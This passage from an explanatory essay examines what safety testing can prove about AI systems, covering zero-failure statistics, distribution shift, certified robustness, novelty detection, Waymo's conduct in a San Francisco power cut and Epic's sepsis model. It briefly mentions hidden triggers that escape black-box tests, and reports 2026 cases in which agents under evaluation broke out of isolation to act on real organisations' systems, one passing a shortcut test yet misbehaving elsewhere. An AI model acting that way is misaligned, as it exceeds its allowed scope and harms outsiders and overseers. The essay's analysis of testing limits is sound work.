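95 per cent upper limit on p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in more than 30 patients.

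The same arithmetic applies to tests in which people try to get harmful output from a language model. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts does not rule out a rate as high as 0.57 per cent, and finding none in 2,100 prompts does not rule out 0.14 per cent. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would produce none in 73 per cent of 313-prompt tests.

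Readers can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from a reported "0%" without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that if the rounding rule is also missing, the figure may not mean zero failures, since 4 in 1,000 also rounds to 0 per cent. Its examples from developers' reports include an OpenAI result based on repeated runs of one task. Repeated runs may not be independent. If a tester runs 30 prompts ten times each without a failure, but the model always repeats its first answer, the 300 runs count as only 30 trials, and the limit is 10 per cent instead of 1.

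*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how to report a count of zero properly. Its evaluation procedure raised no false detections in 20 components, and the paper gives an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the false-detection rate (the exact value; the 3/n approximation gives 15). It adds that this limit is not guaranteed to hold for kinds of component that the test didn't include.

The limit also applies to a single attempt, so the chance of at least one failure over many attempts can be much higher.

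Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that combining several limits compounds the pessimism, because the rates are unlikely to all be at their maximum. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends combining the data with prior knowledge, but warns that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can give conflicting estimates. After 300 clean trials, for example, two common choices give average estimates of 0.33 and 0.17 per cent. Prior knowledge helps with a familiar operation, but testers have little of it about a condition that nobody has met before.

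### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this reasoning concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the number of miles is

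n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million.

The rule of three gives the same answer, about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

More common failures are much easier to study. At a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same fleet would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles, which would take two months. But it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that self-driving cars cause 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, if they do.

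*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the binomial formula above. It probably matters little for the 11 billion figure too, because a fleet driving that far would have about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to be reasonably accurate.

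The human death rate used for comparison can also change during testing. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Developers also keep changing their software, so early test miles may not reflect how the current version drives. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't establish safety before release. Miles driven by paying customers can add to the evidence, but only after release.

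### When later cases come from somewhere else

Both calculations hold only if future cases come from the distribution the tester sampled. If the fleet drove all 275 million miles in dry weather, the limit would apply only to dry weather.

A test can miss a dangerous condition even when the test distribution includes it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden trigger that is rare in testing but common in use. Suppose the trigger always causes a failure, and occurs in one test case in 1,000 but in half of all use. A test of 1,000 cases has a 37 per cent chance of never including the trigger. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, when the true rate in use is 50 per cent.

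To say anything about a new distribution, a tester needs some measure of how far it is from the old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for models that choose between two answers. Leaving aside a correction for small samples, it is

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + d/2 + λ.

The distance d is defined over a whole class of models, such as every possible setting of one network. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of old cases and some fraction of new ones. The largest difference between those two fractions, across all pairs, is d/2. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, on old cases plus new ones, that any single model in the class achieves.

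If a model gets 5 per cent of old cases wrong, d/2 is 30 per cent and λ is 2 per cent, the bound permits an error of 37 per cent on new cases. To see why, suppose the best joint model gets 1 per cent of old cases and 1 per cent of new cases wrong. The two models can then disagree on at most 6 per cent of old cases, since at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. They can disagree on at most 36 per cent of new cases, which is 30 percentage points more. Adding the 1 per cent of new cases that the best joint model gets wrong gives 37 per cent. This is an upper limit, and the model may do much better.

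A hospital that is about to replace its scanner could estimate d by collecting images from both machines and training a program to tell them apart. It wouldn't need any diagnoses, but it might need a great many images. The correction for m images from each machine is

4 · √((2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where v measures how complex the class of models is and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With a million images from each scanner, v = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it adds 68 percentage points. Large networks are far more complex than that, so the bound explains what matters better than it predicts an error rate.

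Estimating λ also requires correct answers for the new cases, and λ can be very large when the right answer changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. A model given only those words can't be right about both, so for that phrase λ is 100 per cent and the bound allows any error rate.

A tester has no images or correct answers from an unforeseen condition, so they know only the first of the three terms. Assuming that the other two are small amounts to assuming that the new condition is harmless.

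### Guarantees within a radius

For some changes, a mathematical guarantee is possible without any sample of the new cases. *Randomised smoothing* can prove that no harmful change to a picture exists within a certain distance, whereas an attack program can only fail to find one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the method, which runs any image classifier on many copies of a picture with random noise added and uses the most common answer.

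Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

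The method works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes must stay the same. In this example, a change of size 0.32 can lower the leading answer's share from 90 per cent to as low as 74 per cent. At 0.64, the share could fall to 50 per cent and the runner-up could tie with it. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

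Those probabilities are estimated from a finite number of trials. If the answer is "cat" for all 100 noisy copies, the probability of other answers could still be as high as about 3 per cent, by the rule of three at 95 per cent confidence. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then at most about 0.94.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 allows a change of about 163 out of 255 to one colour value, or about 5 out of 255 to each of 1,000 values. The attacks on ImageNet described earlier could change every value by up to 4 out of 255. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that can add up to a change of size 6.1, nearly ten times the certified radius.

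Smoothing also reduces accuracy. In the 2019 experiments, the smoothed network with the best result at a radius of 0.5 labelled 67 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its labels were both correct and certified at that radius for only 49 per cent. At a radius of 3, the best network's figures were 44 and 12 per cent.

Rotating a picture or covering the scene with snow usually changes too many colour values to fall inside the radius. Researchers have certified regions of other shapes with other kinds of noise, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes, but they still have to choose the shape in advance. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer won't change, so smoothing can certify a wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.

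### When a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

Even if nobody can bound a system's error under an unforeseen condition, the system might still detect the condition and abstain. This is difficult because developers only have examples of familiar cases. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) compares this to learning a category only from positive examples, as if a child had to learn which animals aren't dogs by looking only at dogs.

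In learning theory, detection is *learnable* if some method, given enough familiar examples, comes as close as desired to the best possible detector for every combination of familiar and new cases under consideration. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that detection is not learnable in general. One obstacle is overlap, where the same scan could come from a familiar or an unfamiliar group of patients. Detection can also be unlearnable without overlap, and they concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

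Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examined which further assumptions would make detection possible.

| Assumption about familiar and new cases | Is detection learnable? | Can the number of examples be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | Not in general | No |
| A minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if familiar cases have a limited range |
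| They never overlap, and the frequencies of one group vary smoothly | Yes | Yes, if familiar cases have a limited range |
| They never overlap, and familiar cases are spread continuously over a region without holes or dents | Yes | No |

Parcel weights illustrate the first two rows. Suppose a detector has a list of 1,000 familiar weights between 1 and 2 kilograms, and a parcel arrives weighing 1.437 kilograms, which isn't on the list. If a new kind of parcel can have any weight that familiar parcels never have, however close to a familiar weight, the detector can't tell whether this parcel is familiar or new.

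Now suppose new kinds always differ from every familiar weight by more than 100 grams. The detector can divide the range into ten bins of 100 grams and accept a parcel only if its bin contains a familiar example. It will never accept a new kind, and it will reject a familiar parcel only if that parcel's bin is empty. The average chance of that is below 0.4 per cent, however common each weight is (at most about 10 / (2.718 × 1,000)).

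Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks may have convenient properties of this kind. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones. These findings give reason for optimism about detecting a new kind of object in a photograph. They don't help with a condition that looks ordinary to the system, and a developer can't check how much a condition will differ from familiar ones before anyone has thought of it.

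Collecting more cases after release doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that adjust their alarm threshold as new, unlabelled cases arrive, and proves that harmless drift and a real influx of unfamiliar cases can produce exactly the same data. A hospital might see more unusual scans because its patients are getting older or because a new disease is spreading. If the detector's scores are identical in both situations, no rule based on them can choose the right threshold for each, so somebody has to examine some of the patients to find out which is happening.

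### Operating limits, monitoring and caps on harm

Developers can respond to these limits by making the system depend less on proof, for example by restricting where and when it operates. The RAND figures are for cars that can drive wherever a person can, but Kalra and Paddock note that other automated vehicles drive themselves only in certain conditions. A restriction doesn't necessarily reduce the test miles required. If human drivers had half as many deaths per mile on the permitted roads as they do overall, showing that the cars match them would take 550 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million.

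Restricting a system's operating conditions makes future trips more likely to resemble the tested ones, which the rule of three requires. Many restrictions are also easy to enforce without detecting novelty. For example, a delivery robot can use a position sensor and a clock to stay within one district and work only in daylight. It could still meet a street carnival within those limits, so restrictions reduce surprises but don't eliminate them.

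Monitoring can catch some of the failures that testing misses. If a new condition raises the failure rate to 1 per cent, people who check 300 cases from it have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, provided they recognise it. Automatic monitors are cheaper, but *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) warns that a distribution shift can invalidate guarantees for monitors of tool-using agents too. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before wide release, followed by scheduled reviews in which regulators can change the safety requirements.

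Capping the harm from each failure reduces the testing needed, and the cap still works if the test turns out to be unrepresentative. Suppose each failure costs at most L dollars. After n clean trials, the upper limit on the average loss per task is 3L/n. In the invoice example, a misdirected payment cost $10,000, so a company willing to lose an average of at most $5 per invoice needs 6,000 clean trials. If the bank refuses any payment above $500 from the agent, 300 clean trials are enough.

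If an agent that pays a company's invoices is limited to $500 per payment, it can't lose more than that at a time, even if conditions change so much that it misdirects every payment. The bank has to enforce the cap, because an agent that misreads an invoice might also misread its own spending limit. The bank should also cap the daily total, or the agent could make the same $500 payment a hundred times. Employees would have to approve larger invoices themselves, so the agent would save the company less time.

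## Failures and performance in actual use

Records of actual use show how AI systems behave in conditions that no tester arranged. Some are detailed enough to compare with what the developer had prepared for. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and one of the fullest records covers how they behaved during a power cut in San Francisco.

### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to its state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

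This worked for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and attributes the delays to the backlog. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's account doesn't mention this, so it is unclear whether lost connections made the delays worse.

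The city kept its own records, which only partly overlap with the other account. They appear in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Waymo's account | City records |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark signals detected | – |
| 2:20 p.m. | No notable problems at dark signals | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
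| 3:00 p.m. | Some cars return to depots because Waymo's own buildings have lost power | Dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline at about this time |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual volume | – |
| 5:28 p.m. | – | Staff report that a Waymo car is blocking an ambulance |
| 5:55 p.m. | Ride service suspended | Staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Cars park or return to depots | Largest number of reported incidents |

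Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. It says that the car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of them, and that some had nothing to do with dark traffic signals. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 robotaxis were in the area, so it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

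### What Waymo had prepared for

Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages. In a letter to SFCTA a year before the power cut, Waymo (2024) cited tens of billions of simulated miles and hundreds of daily encounters with emergency vehicles and scenes. The letter doesn't mention power cuts, though Waymo may have simulated one.

Waymo called the outage a novel challenge. The city agencies replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen, whatever the industry calls them. Both were partly right. A dark traffic signal was adverse but familiar for a single car, but Waymo had never before dealt with hundreds of cars requesting help during the same few hours.

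A test with one car at one dark signal would miss this problem, because the queue forms only when many cars need help at once. Suppose N cars each send r requests a minute, and each request takes an assistant t minutes. The work then needs N · r · t assistants, and a queue grows if fewer are available. Waymo had about 70, according to The Voice of San Francisco. To illustrate with invented request rates and answer times, if 800 cars each ask once every 40 minutes and an answer takes two minutes, 40 assistants are enough. If each car asks once every 20 minutes, the work needs 80. Seventy assistants can answer only 35 of the 40 requests that arrive each minute, so at first the queue grows by five cars a minute. Any shared helpdesk has such a limit.

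There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders five times during an earlier emergency and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Was stopping a safe failure?

Each car that requested confirmation had detected its own uncertainty and did not proceed on a guess. On a quiet street with an assistant ready to answer, this is a graceful failure, because the car waits a few seconds and then continues.

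During the power cut, cars that stopped and waited delayed emergency vehicles and public transit. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way to a call. Another car fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach a working fire. A public transit vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes behind a stationary car. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency thinks the true number was higher, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

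Recovery was weak because it relied on the same overloaded people as the original request. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. Some cars were also blocking one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

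Stopping in a traffic lane was therefore safe for one car waiting briefly, but not for a fleet that couldn't get prompt help. Pulling over would have been safer where there was room, and Waymo eventually instructed its cars to do so. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. But the software made a car's next move depend on a quick reply from a person, so the management failure is hard to separate from the software.

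Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it leaves more decisions to the driving software at intersections where the cars used to request confirmation. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company described better training for hotline staff but declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

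California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. According to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, operators must respond to first responders within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official request. The state had proposed these rules two months before the outage, so they weren't a response to it.

Better handling of dark traffic signals doesn't prevent other failures in a traffic jam. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymo cars that sat in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours.

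### Cars that did not stop

In 13 incidents around Phoenix and San Francisco, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered active freeway construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo suspended freeway driving and recalled about 4,000 cars.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways over what it called "recurring incursions". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

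Roadworks are a known hazard, and in the simulated driving tests described earlier, a research model failed at a construction site once the cones were gone. Those tests used different software, so they didn't predict Waymo's failure, but they showed that this kind of mistake was possible. These incidents are in one respect more worrying than the stops at dark signals, because a car that enters a closed work zone has apparently not detected a problem, so nothing triggers a request for help.

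### Crash rates

Waymo's crash record looks much better than these incidents might suggest, though the peer-reviewed evidence comes largely from the company's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel and divides crashes into eleven types. According to a summary in Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes involving only one vehicle were also significantly less common. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police.

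A newer study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from outside the company but hasn't yet been peer reviewed. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Companies must report even trivial bumps involving automated cars to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report theirs. The researchers therefore kept only the crashes that a person would typically report to the police, which were 22 per cent of the 736 they examined.

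Carrier Management (2026) reports 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places. At the human rate, the same miles would have produced about 200 crashes (64 / 0.32). Chance could easily move a count of 64 up or down by about 16, which would put the reduction between 60 and 76 per cent, so the difference is too large to be luck. The reduction varied by city and, if Phoenix's 76 per cent is a guide, was greatest where driving conditions may have been easiest.

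A comparison of deaths would need more than five times as much driving as these 50 million miles, even if no deaths occurred. The study also provides little evidence about novel conditions. Suppose the 829 cars in the San Francisco outage each drove 50 miles that day. They would account for about 41,000 miles, or less than 0.1 per cent of 50 million. Even if their crash rate had been ten times the usual one, the overall rate would have risen by less than 1 per cent. A car that blocks an ambulance without touching it wouldn't appear in the figures, because it isn't in a crash.

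On ordinary days, Waymo's cars can crash much less often than human drivers do, but they can still fail together in a way that human drivers don't.

### Sepsis warnings in a Michigan hospital

In an older case from medicine, a customer checked a developer's figures. Epic's patient-record software for hospitals included a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the program, but there was little public, independent evidence of its accuracy.

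Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

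Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold used, the program missed 1,709 of these (two-thirds) and raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Staff would have needed to investigate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The program flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians hadn't treated promptly, the patients it could have helped most.

Part of the gap may come from differences in how each side defined sepsis and its onset, rather than from the change of hospital. The program had no way to signal that its scores were less reliable in Michigan, so a patient it missed simply had a low score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later found that the original model did worse when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. Some of its apparent performance may therefore have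 come from signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

Epic revised the program in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. That should make the training data more similar to the patients it will be used on. But each hospital then has a different model, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that the program will work at another. The 2021 figures also don't measure the revised version's performance.

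### Evaluations that reached real systems

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had acted on real organisations' systems in 2026, during evaluations that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI's case was the July break-in mentioned earlier.

Evaluators wrongly assumed that nothing an agent did in the test could affect anyone outside it. They rely on isolation to limit harm, so they can let an agent attempt things that a released product should refuse. If the isolation fails, the agent is in actual use, possibly without the filters and monitors that customers' versions have. Evaluators also cannot rely on the agent to notice, since models have mistaken real systems for simulated ones before.

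OpenAI based the forbidden-shortcut test on its own incident. Astra always passed that test but still misbehaved in AISI's related exercise. A test modelled on a past incident is a good check against a repeat, but the next incident may differ in an important detail.

In both the power cut and the agent incidents, a safeguard outside the model failed. Waymo's cars depended on people who could answer quickly, and the evaluations depended on a barrier around the test. Most of the published tests leave out this kind of failure, which scoring the model alone would not reveal.

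### What incident records cannot show

Incident records seldom include how often a system encountered the condition in which it failed. Waymo came unusually close for the power cut, reporting that its vehicles crossed 7,000 dark signals and made 1,593 long stops. But dividing the stops by the crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because some of the stops happened away from dark signals and for other reasons.

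Raw counts can be even more misleading. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November 2026. Waymo may also have driven most of the miles, so this count doesn't show that its cars crash more often. Most operators don't publish their mileage, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't compare their crash rates.

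Jang tried to avoid this problem by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. Among 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The method needs no mileage data, but it can't show whether any type of crash became rarer. If a company's cars had twice as many crashes of every type, the shares would be the same.

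The reports also depend on the companies that write them. Jang found that in at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag opened, the operator's written account didn't mention it, although another field in the same report did. Severity is also hard to compare, because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers who could be injured. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often crashes injured someone.

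Waymo first claimed that its count of stops in the power cut was confidential, then released it voluntarily three weeks later. Otherwise, the public would have had only the city's count of 42 incidents and videos of stranded cars. Outsiders know about the 2026 agent incidents largely because the developers reported them and METR investigated OpenAI's case. A company that looked less carefully for failures, or published less about them, would appear to have fewer.

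Striking failures also get more attention than dull ones. People share videos of a row of taxis with flashing hazard lights, but a sepsis score that is slightly too low can easily go unnoticed. Michigan's researchers found those errors only by reviewing every hospital stay, including the thousands without an alert.
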